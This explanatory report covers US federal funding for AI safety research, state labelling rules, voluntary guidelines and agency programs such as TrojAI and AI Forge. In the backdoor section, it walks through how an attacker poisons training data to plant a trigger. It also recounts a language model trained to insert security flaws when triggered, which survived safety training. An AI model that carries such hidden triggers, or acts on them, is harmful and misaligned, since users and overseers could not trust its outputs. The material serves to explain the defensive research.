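# United States public funding for AI safety research, AI content labelling and voluntary ethical guidelines

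## Who decides on AI research money, labels and ethical guidelines in the United States?

The United States has no single law on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The federal government funds some AI safety research, and a number of states require companies to tell people when they are looking at AI-generated content or dealing with an AI system. For much of the rest, the country relies on voluntary guidelines and companies' promises about their own conduct. Congress decides the amount of research money, state legislatures write most of the binding rules, and federal agencies publish the main official guidelines.

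Congress defined AI broadly in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now a chapter of the U.S. Code. The Act defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for goals that people set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Chatbots and image generators fit that definition and, on a plain reading, software that filters spam or scores loan applications does too.

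### Safety research, labels and guidelines

AI safety research is work on making AI systems reliable, testable, secure and faithful to their intended purpose. A university team might use a federal grant to find out whether a chatbot that answers medical questions still gives safe answers when a patient misspells the name of a drug. The grant requires the team to do the work and account for the money, but it does not require the chatbot's maker to read the results or change the product. The field has no clear boundary, and agencies define it differently. One budget might list a project on helping self-driving cars cope with snow as safety research, while another lists it as robotics.

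A content label is a notice or hidden mark showing that someone used AI to make or alter a picture, recording or text. A familiar example is the line "made with AI" under a video in a social media feed. Some laws also require labels on AI systems themselves, such as a notice telling customers that no human is typing the replies in a chat window. A legislature can require companies to attach labels and fine those that don't, but it cannot make viewers notice the labels or believe them. A label also doesn't show whether content is accurate, since an AI-made chart can be correct and an ordinary photograph with a false caption needs no AI label.

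A voluntary guideline is a statement of good practice that carries no penalty of its own. The main federal one is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published in 2023. A bank might use it before letting software screen loan applications, to decide who checks the software for mistakes and who can switch it off. A bank that ignores the framework breaks no law, but it must still follow ordinary lending law. Guidelines sometimes gain legal force. A legislature can write one into a statute, and a company that publicly promises to follow one and then does not may face a charge of deceiving its customers.

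### Who holds which power

Under the Constitution, Congress must appropriate money by law before it can leave the Treasury, as Saturno and Lynch explain in *The Appropriations Process* (2023), a guide for the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. An authorization sets up a program and may name a sum for it, while an appropriation lets an agency commit the money. A program can therefore exist in law for years with little or no funding, and a report that Congress has "authorized" a sum for AI research does not mean that the money is available to spend.

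Once an appropriation is law, agencies generally may not spend more or less than the stated sum or use it for another purpose, according to Saturno and Lynch. But the Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), described agencies' use of their fiscal 2026 money as "in flux", because reported grant terminations, frozen funds and staff cuts could disrupt normal operations. An enacted figure is therefore better evidence of what Congress wanted than of what researchers received.

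There is no central fund for research either. Each agency plans research mostly for its own mission, and analysts calculate the federal total by adding up the agencies' figures. The Congressional Research Service found that the Defense Department accounted for 62 percent of all research and development money in the president's request for fiscal 2026, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major source of support for university research, for 2 percent. Anyone who wants a figure for AI safety research has to look in several agencies' budgets.

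The president acts mainly through executive orders, which are written directives to officials in the executive branch. An order can set deadlines and priorities for agencies, but it cannot provide new funding or, without existing legal authority, impose duties on a private company. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, for example, was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The whole order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court.

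Agencies turn statutes and orders into standards and rules. NIST's standards are voluntary unless another law or a contract makes them binding. A rule is binding if Congress has given the agency the power to make it, but only on those the agency has authority over. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issues Binding Operational Directives, which bind civilian federal agencies but not private companies.

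State legislatures pass most of the AI law that binds companies, and state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce it, often by suing. The rules differ by state, and Trump complained of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" in a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Fifty is the number of states, not of AI laws, but companies that operate nationally share his complaint about differing rules. He also singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning automated decisions that treat protected groups worse than others. An executive order cannot by itself override a state statute, but Congress can, through what lawyers call preemption. Courts settle disputes over whether Congress has done so.

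### The yearly budget cycle

Figures for AI research funding come from different stages of the yearly budget cycle, and the figure from one stage can be double the figure from another. The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026. NSF's budget figures for that year, for example, differed widely between stages.

1. **The request.** Agencies draw up budgets, the White House Office of Management and Budget revises them, and the president sends the result to Congress. The deadline is the first Monday in February. The 2027 request came out on April 3, as the behavioral science federation FABBS noted in *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). For NSF the administration asked for $3,963.2 million, against $8,750 million enacted for 2026, by the count in CGS's *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations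 Table* (2026), which the Council of Graduate Schools compiled. A request records what an administration wants, and no agency can spend it.

2. **The committee bill.** The House and Senate each have an appropriations committee with 12 subcommittees, and one of these, for Commerce, Justice and Science, covers both NSF and NIST. The House version would give NSF $7 billion, a 20 percent cut, as McKenzie reported in *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (2026). It left the subcommittee in April on an 8–6 party-line vote. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its text until November 12. In its summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the figure for NSF is $8.8 billion. By mid-November, then, three very different sums were in circulation as NSF's 2027 budget, and none of them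 was law.

3. **The explanatory statement.** An appropriations bill mostly gives each account a lump sum. The committee sets out in an accompanying document how it expects agencies to divide the money. In the House this is a committee report, and the Senate committee released its 2027 version as an explanatory statement. Such documents matter a good deal for AI, since a small program may appear there and nowhere in the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* names AI among the research fields that the committee wants to support at NSF and NIST. The text does not bind agencies as a statute does, but Saturno and Lynch observe that agencies tend to heed it. Congress can also make such language binding by incorporating it into the law itself.

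4. **The enacted law.** Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president normally signs it. The result can be far from the request. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration sought $3.9 billion for NSF, and Congress provided 124 percent more than that, by the Congressional Research Service's calculation. Even enacted figures need some care. For fiscal 2025, CGS lists $8,826 million for NSF, while the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) has $9.1 billion. Differences of that size can arise when one count includes supplemental money and another leaves it out.

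5. **The stopgap resolution.** When Congress misses the October 1 deadline, it can pass a continuing resolution, which provides temporary funding, usually at or near the previous year's level. Without one, agencies that depend on yearly appropriations have to shut down much of their work, as happened for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. Congress moved early the next year. The House cleared a resolution on September 1, 2026, by 370 votes to 48, to cover the period through December 11, as Smith reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026).

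The Office of Management and Budget had proposed a rule that would substantially change how agencies award grants, and critics argued that it would let politics outweigh merit. Smith noted that Congress, in the September stopgap resolution, barred the office from putting the rule into effect while the stopgap lasts. This matters for AI safety research at universities, much of which depends on grants.

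There is reason to read the president's fiscal 2027 request cautiously. Congress rejected most of a similar cut to NSF for fiscal 2026, and both committees' 2027 figures are again well above the request. The request still has some value as evidence because the officials who wrote it also run the agencies that award the grants.

### Presidential policy since 2023

Presidents have changed course on AI more quickly than Congress has. The main steps were these:

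- **October 2023:** President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and set agencies to work on AI standards and testing.
- **January 2025:** Trump repealed Biden's order and, in a new one published by the Federal Register (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", with an action plan due within 180 days.
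- **July 2025:** The White House released that plan, the AI Action Plan, a list of steps for agencies to speed up AI development and clear away rules that the administration considered obstacles.
- **December 2025:** Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register dates to December 11, in an attempt to curb state AI laws.
- **June 2026:** Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may choose to give the government early access to certain highly capable models.

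On September 29, 2026, Trump told executive agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The instruction covers websites, reports, letters and other documents that are not statutes, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that outperforms people at nearly everything, but Trump's order applies the term to anything that meets the existing statutory definition of AI, which can include a spam filter. He also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

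Agencies have followed the order unevenly. The State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but kept the old term in legal language and historical records, as DiMolfetta and Heckman reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026). Giella found that an Energy Department announcement of "Super Intelligence" awards still used "AI" in the descriptions of half of its 12 listed projects. Anyone searching federal documents from October 2026 onward therefore needs both terms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". This report uses "AI" because it is still the term in the statutes.

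## How much does the federal government spend on AI safety research?

No official figure exists, because federal budget tables have no line for AI safety. Estimates based on existing budget lines range from about $11 million a year for the federal testing center alone to about $255 million for all research that plausibly concerns trustworthy or secure AI. These amounts are 0.3 percent and 6 percent of federal AI research spending. The testing center, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

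### Why there is no official total

The closest thing to a government-wide account comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. The latest edition of its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) divides $11.6 billion of computing research in fiscal 2025 among 12 subject areas, including AI.

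Agencies report AI research in two categories. NITRD calls a project "core" if AI is its main subject, and "crosscut" if AI is only part of a project about something else. For example, a project to build a large database of medical scans might go under data management, with the part that trains software to read the scans also listed in the crosscut table.

Neither layer has a separate budget line for safety. Within the AI area, NITRD describes research on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems, meaning people's ability to see why a system acts as it does and to correct it. Most definitions of safety research would include this work. NITRD lists it under "security and resilience", one of six focus areas, none of which has a dollar figure. Methods for testing AI come under another focus area. Robots' physical safety comes under robotics, and some work on protecting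 AI from attack comes under cyber security.

Officials could also reasonably classify some grants as either safety or capabilities research. For example, a team that finds out why a model makes mistakes may make it both safer and more capable.

### Federal AI research by agency

Federal agencies had an estimated $4.19 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025, up from $3.91 billion in 2024. The 2025 total consists of $2,357.4 million of core research and $1,833.9 million of crosscut. The table combines the two amounts for each agency, in millions of dollars.

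| Agency | Fiscal 2025, estimate | Fiscal 2026, request |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,264.9 | 748.2 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 890.1 | 516.7 |
| Defense Department, with its research agency DARPA | 854.5 | 636.1 |
| Energy Department, with its nuclear security agency | 645.7 | 530.9 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health | 158.2 | 50.1 |
| Agriculture Department | 111.1 | 99.3 |
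| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 55.5 | 54.1 |
| Veterans Affairs Department | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Homeland Security Department | 41.6 | 43.6 |
| All others | 120.7 | 92.8 |
| **Total** | **4,191.3** | **2,822.8** |

The National Institutes of Health account for the largest share, but more than three quarters of that is crosscut funding, mostly in data management. NIST, which does much of the government's work on AI testing and standards, accounts for 1.3 percent of the total.

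The 2025 column shows what Congress enacted, not the grants that agencies then made. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, takes part in the program but has no row in the tables. The 2026 column shows only what the president requested in May 2025, although NITRD published it a year later, after Congress had settled the 2026 budget. NITRD notes that actual spending on computing research tends to exceed requests, so part of the apparent drop between the columns comes from comparing enacted funding with a request.

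### Three ways to count safety research

The counts below use fiscal 2025 figures where they exist, and each one includes the count above it.

| What counts as safety research | Sum | Share of federal AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Programs named for safety: the testing center alone | about $11 million | 0.3 percent |
| The above, plus testing and standards: all AI research at NIST | $55.5 million | 1.3 percent |
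| The above, plus trustworthy or secure AI: AI work within cyber security and privacy at all agencies | $255.4 million | 6.1 percent |

The narrow count comes from subtraction. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, a July 2026 briefing paper from the House Science Committee, put the testing center's budget at $27 million if Congress grants a requested increase of $16.053 million, which leaves about $11 million without it. This compares a fiscal 2026 budget with a 2025 total, but NIST's AI funding barely changed between those years. The count omits NSF grant programs with "safety" in their names because the government-wide tables do not list them separately, so it is too low even by its own definition.

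The middle count is based on the assumptions that all of NIST's AI work concerns testing or standards, which is roughly the agency's job, and that no other agency does such work. The Food and Drug Administration had $38.3 million for AI research in 2025. If all of that went into testing medical AI, which is plausible for a regulator but not shown in the tables, the count would rise to $93.8 million, or 2.2 percent.

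The wide count is much rougher. It adds $199.9 million that agencies reported as AI research within cyber security and privacy. Some of that pays for protecting AI systems, but some pays for using AI to protect other things, such as computer networks, which is not AI safety research in the usual sense. A third of the $199.9 million, $65.9 million, belongs to the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. The count also leaves out any safety work within the core AI budgets of agencies other than NIST, which could be the larger error. If a tenth of those budgets went to safety, the total would nearly double, to about $486 million, or 11.6 percent.

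The middle count is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require guessing how agencies split a budget line. Estimates of federal AI safety spending in the hundreds of millions probably include a good deal of ordinary cybersecurity.

The wide count would also have shrunk fastest under the president's 2026 request. Spending on AI work within cyber security and privacy would have dropped from $199.9 million to $65.6 million. The health agency's share would have fallen to zero, and NSF's from $44 million to $9.7 million. By the same method, the wide count would have been about $120 million, or 4.2 percent of a smaller total.

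### The budgets for fiscal 2026 and 2027

Congress finished the 2026 budget at the end of January 2026 and largely preserved core research funding despite the president's request, according to *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from the mechanical engineers' society ASME. NIST received $1.85 billion, although $663 million of that was for one-time projects chosen by Congress. NIST's budget included $56 million for AI. There is no government-wide AI total for the enacted 2026 budget.

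The table sets the 2026 figures beside those for 2027, in millions of dollars. The House and Senate columns come from committee bills.

| | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill | 2027 Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 8,750 | 3,963 | 7,000 | about 8,830 |
| NIST, all funds | 1,847 | 854 | 1,300 | about 1,100 |
| NIST, without Congress's own projects | 1,184 | 854 | 1,025 | not separated |
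| AI work at NIST | 56 | 73 | not separated | not separated |

The request would cut NSF's budget by 55 percent. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) also gives a higher total of $4.86 billion, but that includes $900 million for an Antarctic research ship. According to the House Science Committee, NSF expected to fund 7 percent of competitive proposals at the requested level, down from 18 percent. The agency would also close its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, a natural source of funding for research on how people use and trust AI.

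AI would be cut less than other fields. NSF requested $655 million for AI, about a quarter less than the 2025 figure in the government-wide tables, if both documents count AI the same way. AI's share of the agency's budget would rise from about 10 percent to 17 percent. At NIST, AI work would gain $17 million, while quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. Nearly all of the AI increase would go to the testing center. The administration was therefore asking for more federal AI testing and much less university science.

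The Senate's November draft has protections that the House bill lacks, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. The draft rejects the closure of the social science directorate and requires NSF to publish its funding opportunities on time. But the cover notice on the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) describes the text as a draft for the committee and its staff, "in preparation for markup", when members amend a bill and vote on it.

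The current stopgap expires on December 11, 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another stopgap looked most likely as Congress returned from its Thanksgiving break. The administration reportedly suggested one lasting until March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, said he was not hearing anyone talk about finishing the yearly spending bills before then.

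If Congress passed another stopgap bill at existing funding levels, NSF would avoid the requested cut for some months, but NIST's AI work would stay near $56 million unless the bill made an exception.

### Planned and actual grants

NSF made about 11,380 awards a year from 2021 to 2024 and about 8,650 in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985, according to figures the Association of American Universities took from the tracking group Grant Witness. Awards fell further in fiscal 2026. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reported that by early September NSF had issued over 40 percent fewer research grants than in recent years. Two weeks later, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the agency was still more than a billion dollars behind on grants.

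Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) relays a later New York Times report that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion over the year, about a fifth of its main research budget. That is more than five times the broadest estimate of spending on AI safety research.

Some of the withheld money may still go to AI. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026) summarizes an August *Nature* report that $1 billion was held in a central account that NSF's regular grant programs could not use. An unnamed NSF employee said most of it was for a new program on major research challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI.

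The same report also attributed the fall in grants to a change in how NSF pays for them. NSF used to pay for many projects in yearly installments, but it now pays for most of them in full at the start. That leaves less for new grants even when total spending stays the same, so the number of grants has probably fallen faster than spending. NSF said it was concentrating on longer and larger awards. It has also announced 12 calls for proposals worth over $1.5 billion, which it described as money for foundational research.

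Congress had tried to limit such changes for 2026 by directing that no NSF directorate lose more than 5 percent of its 2024 funding. NSF still cut hundreds of individual programs by up to 30 percent, according to Eos' *NSF cuts hundreds of science program budgets*. Critics accused the agency of defying Congress, although a cut of that size to one program does not by itself break the limit on a whole directorate.

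NSF may still be able to award the withheld money. Its research funds last two years, so it has until the end of September 2027 to award its fiscal 2026 money. Unspent funds at the National Institutes of Health mostly expire after one year, as the Good Science Project's *US science agencies have money; can they spend it?* explains.

It is hard to tell how all this has affected AI safety, because the published counts sort grants by scientific field, not purpose. AI as a whole has fared better than most subjects. In the social science directorate, the few new grants went mainly to AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, while sociology and economics received none. But a university group that studies AI failures through an ordinary computer science program faces the same shortage as other groups in that program.

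### The Genesis Mission, Britain and private money

The government's most prominent AI research effort, the Genesis Mission, focuses on using AI rather than making it safe. Trump launched it in November 2025 through Executive Order 14363, which directs the Energy Department to connect federal supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one AI-driven platform. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. By March 2026 the department had signed agreements with 24 organizations, published 26 scientific challenges and invited applications for funding.

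The House Science Committee links two sums in a 2025 budget law to the mission: $150 million for preparing scientific data for AI, and $115 million for national security uses of AI. Together they provide a one-time total of $265 million, which is slightly more than the broadest count of yearly spending on safety research and about 24 times the narrowest. The Energy Department later announced 12 project awards worth $159 million, according to the University of Washington, which won one of them. The average award, about $13 million, is larger than the testing center's yearly budget before the requested increase.

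In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of the American testing center. That is about 11 times the American center's annual budget, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the British money was for more than one year.

In February 2025, the private foundation Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. That is more than the testing center would get in a year, even with the requested increase, and nearly three quarters of NIST's whole AI budget.

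There is no reliable equivalent figure for AI companies. Their accounts normally give research spending as a single total, and safety research is harder to separate from other work than it is in government, since much of the work that makes a chatbot safer also makes it a better product.

### The argument over public funding

Supporters of more public money argue that safety research is a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they paid for it. If a university team found a reliable way to tell when a model behaves well only because it is being tested, every developer could use the method, so each has some reason to wait for another to pay for it. Skeptics reply that companies already have a strong motive to fund this research, because unreliable products lose customers and attract lawsuits. This is true of failures that customers notice, but the motive is weaker when the harm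 would fall on outsiders or the failure is rare and hard to trace.

There is also some evidence that good research goes unfunded. In 2021 Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, told Congress that the agency was funding only half of what it could have, though he was talking about science in general rather than AI safety.

Another argument for public funding is that it makes researchers more independent of AI developers. A company that tests its own model chooses the tests and decides what to publish, whereas a scientist on a federal grant can report an embarrassing result without risking a job at that company. But federal funding can leave researchers dependent on an administration, which is a reason to want several kinds of funder. An August 2025 executive order requires senior political appointees to review discretionary grants, and $5 million of the testing center's requested increase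 is for publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

Opponents point out that the companies have the models, the computing power and much of the talent. SCSP (2024), a technology and national security think tank, observed that well-resourced companies such as OpenAI and Google dominated the field. A professor with a grant cannot examine the inner workings of a model that its maker keeps private. Supporters answer that scientists can study open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and NITRD lists wider access to such models among the agencies' aims. This answer is only partly convincing, since results from open models may not hold for the most capable private ones. Developers may also give the government early access to some models under the June 2026 executive order, but that does not give university researchers access.

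The other main objection is that agencies move too slowly for a field that changes every few months. Recent events at NSF support this. It had no Senate-confirmed director for much of 2026, Trump dismissed all 22 members of its governing board in April, and more than a billion dollars went unawarded. Supporters can fairly reply that political decisions caused much of this delay, and that some research, such as work on how to measure a model's reliability, stays useful for years. But while NSF is holding back money it already has, a larger appropriation alone would not guarantee more safety research.

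## What safety research have federal agencies paid for?

Since 2019, federal agencies have paid for research on keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, protecting them from attempts to trick them, finding hidden backdoors in them, and detecting faked media. Universities and contractors do most of the research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs the main defense programs, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) runs the main programs for the intelligence agencies. Of the seven programs in the table, four have ended or no longer take proposals.

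| Program | Funder | Problem | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with private partners | Showing that a system is safe to use | Closed to new proposals |
| TRAILS | NSF and NIST | Making AI worthy of public trust | Five-year award, due to end in 2028 |
| GARD | DARPA | Inputs designed to fool AI | Finished |
| SemaFor | DARPA | Manipulated media | Finished |
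| AI Quantified | DARPA | Mathematical guarantees of performance | Under way |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Hidden backdoors in AI models | Finished |
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | Interpretability, control and robustness | First call for proposals closed |

### NSF's grants for safe and trustworthy AI

NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in February 2023. It planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects, each lasting up to three or four years. Two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, were partners in the program, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to researchers.

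In the 2023 call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF told applicants to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, name the conditions under which it would hold and explain how they would test it. A team building a delivery robot, for instance, might promise that in daylight and light rain the robot would never enter a road while a car was close. The team would then have to show how often the promise held. The larger projects, with budgets of up to $1.5 million, also had to run experiments on an actual system.

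NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate, which was one way to deal with the blurred line between safety and capabilities research. It also excluded work on defenses against attackers. But the failures it wanted researchers to study included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central worry in research on advanced AI.

NSF announced the first awards, totaling $10.9 million, in October 2023. They went to 11 projects, according to ExecutiveGov, or about $1 million each. Several projects concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The second and last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the program and makes no new awards through it. Some earlier grants are probably still funding work. GrantEngine, a website that copies grant records, lists a project funded by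 NSF and Open Philanthropy that tests self-driving software on small-scale cars and runs until July 2027.

Each team chose its own definition of safety and its own tests, so the results appear in separate academic papers that nobody can combine into a single measure of what the $20 million achieved.

In May 2023, NSF and NIST announced $20 million over five years for a research center called the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS). The University of Maryland leads it with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. Its researchers study how people come to trust AI systems and how the people a system affects could take part in its design. TRAILS has given some of its money as small seed grants to teams at its member universities, but outside researchers cannot apply to it for funding as they could to NSF's safety program.

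### DARPA's work on deception and guarantees

Small changes to a picture can make AI software misread it. When DARPA (2019) launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), it cited a case in which researchers altered a stop sign so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit, though a human driver would still have recognized it. Earlier defenses mostly worked against attacks their designers already knew about, and DARPA wanted defenses that would work against new ones.

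Intel, which led one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described its part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The program's most lasting products were testing tools. DARPA (2021) described a testbed called Armory, in which researchers could run known attacks against a defense, change the scenario and see whether the defense still worked. Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library that outside researchers started and GARD helped develop. In March 2024 DARPA handed tools from the program to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

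GARD did not produce the general guarantee of resistance to deceptive inputs that it was named for. The government still listed such resistance among its research priorities in 2026, two years after the handover.

DARPA's Semantic Forensics program, or SemaFor, began around 2020 and funded research on detecting fake images, video, audio and text. Researchers looked for mistakes in meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a face or a news photograph that did not fit its caption. They also tried to work out where a fake came from and whether its maker meant harm. As the program was ending in 2024, DARPA published a catalog of open-source detection tools and started a public challenge to improve the detection of AI-generated images. Such detectors try to recognize unlabeled fakes, so they can still be useful when a forger has removed the marks that labeling laws require.

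DARPA's current program on guarantees, AI Quantified, addresses a weakness in how people test AI. Most tests resemble school exams. In *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA argues that there is no reason to expect the same answers if someone rewords the questions, let alone uses the system for real work. The program's researchers are testing whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can show in advance when a system will have a given ability and when it won't. DARPA calls this a hypothesis, and a fair test could well fail to support it.

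DARPA issued the call for proposals in June 2024 and closed it that August (DARPA, 2024). Sixteen months later, the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation framework and run tests for the program (*Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025).

### How a backdoor gets into an AI model

IARPA's TrojAI program has the fullest public record of the seven. It dealt with backdoors, also called trojans, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular signal. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of software that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but has been secretly trained by an enemy to treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

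An attacker could plant a backdoor in software that reads traffic signs like this:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small red shape, and a false answer, such as "speed limit".
2. He adds the red shape to some of the stop signs in the training pictures and labels those signs "speed limit".
3. The model learns to read signs correctly and, along with that, learns the false rule about red shapes.
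4. The buyer tests the model on ordinary pictures. None of them contains the trigger, so the model passes.
5. Once the model is in use, the attacker puts a red sticker on a real stop sign.

The attacker needs to control only a little of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, cites attacks that succeeded with 1 percent of the data, and in some settings with 0.005 percent. Large training sets often consist of links to many websites, and an attacker can buy a domain whose registration has lapsed and replace the pictures there. Someone with access to the finished model can instead change its internal numbers, known as weights.

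Language models can have backdoors as well. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and some of it made the model better at recognizing its trigger.

### What TrojAI tested and found

TrojAI researchers had to detect backdoors in finished models without access to the training data, as a buyer might. The testers, led by NIST, built thousands of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Research teams wrote detection programs and sent them to NIST, which ran the programs offline on models withheld from the teams. This kept the teams from tuning their programs to the test models or inspecting those models by hand.

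The teams settled on two main methods:

- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it became much less effective on large models.
- **Trigger inversion** works backward. The program searches for a small change to the input that pushes the model toward one particular answer. If a tiny patch turns almost any stop sign into a speed limit, the model probably has a backdoor. This takes far more computing power, but it was arguably the more successful method.

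The table shows the best trigger-inversion scores in the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list them. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means the detector rated every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one.

| Type of model | Models built | Best scores, by round |
|---|---|---|
| Text models for single tasks | 6,882 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
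| Cybersecurity models | 2,568 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning agents | 1,912 | 1.00 |
| Object detectors | 918 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Large language models | 194 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **19,264** | |

The perfect score for large language models is less impressive than it looks, because the test set for that round contained only 12 models. The testers also tried the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.0 in the official round, on 12 other language models whose triggers worked less reliably. The worst of the four did little better than guessing. An attacker might well accept an unreliable trigger if they can try it many times. On an earlier set of question-answering models, by contrast, unreliable triggers typically lowered the detectors' scores by less than 0.05.

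The evidence is better for one of the methods behind those scores. A team at Purdue University wrote a program called BAIT, which searches for the attacker's planned reply instead of the trigger. A backdoored language model has learned that reply as a fixed string of words, so once given the first word, it tends to produce the rest with unusual confidence, whatever the question was. BAIT tries each entry in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and flags the model if a long, near-certain reply follows. Across 125 language models, most of which the team had prepared, BAIT scored 0.98 on average, against 0.61 for older methods the team adapted for comparison.

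Detectors often did worse outside the round they were built for. A detector for image models usually needed substantial rework before it could work on text models, and many were sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained. NIST warns on the program's public leaderboard that the scores do not show how good a detector is in general.

False alarms were also a persistent problem. A clean model can learn shortcuts that look much like backdoors, such as treating anything on grass as a cow. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". They add to the false alarms, but they are still real weaknesses because an attacker could exploit them just like planted backdoors.

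Late in the program, teams also tried to remove backdoors without ruining the model. The testers scored each attempt by multiplying the fraction of the trigger's success rate that the repair eliminated by the fraction of the model's normal accuracy that it preserved. A repair that cut the trigger's success rate from 100 percent to 20 percent and the model's accuracy from 90 percent to 81 percent would score 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. On image models, deleting suspect weights scored 0.52, while the best method from the research institute SRI International scored at least 0.94.

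Even so, Reese and colleagues concluded that complete removal remains unsolved, since nobody can be sure that a repaired model is clean. They judged the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models. They recommended several layers of protection, including checks on where a model came from and monitoring while it is in use. For a buyer, a clean result from a TrojAI detector is useful evidence about a small model of a familiar type but weak evidence about a chatbot.

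The government-wide research tables do not show what TrojAI cost.

### What agencies have funded since the AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new program, led by DARPA with NSF and the federal testing center, "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Interpretability research studies why a model behaves as it does. Control research develops ways to keep a system within limits people set, and adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate attack. The plan also recommended that science agencies improve the measurement and evaluation of AI, invest in places where people can test it safely, and hold an event at which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses. The plan itself provided no money for this work.

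The main response to the plan's research provisions is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF run together. DARPA (2026) presents it as a way to reduce the risk of basic research that AI companies might later pay for themselves. *Frontier AI for National Security*, by the program's manager (Marge, 2026), traces the research agenda to a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and 15 chief AI officers from the military and intelligence agencies. The workshop led to a list of 15 challenges, five in each of the three areas. They include finding out why an AI agent failed after a long series of steps and building secure enclosures for agents.

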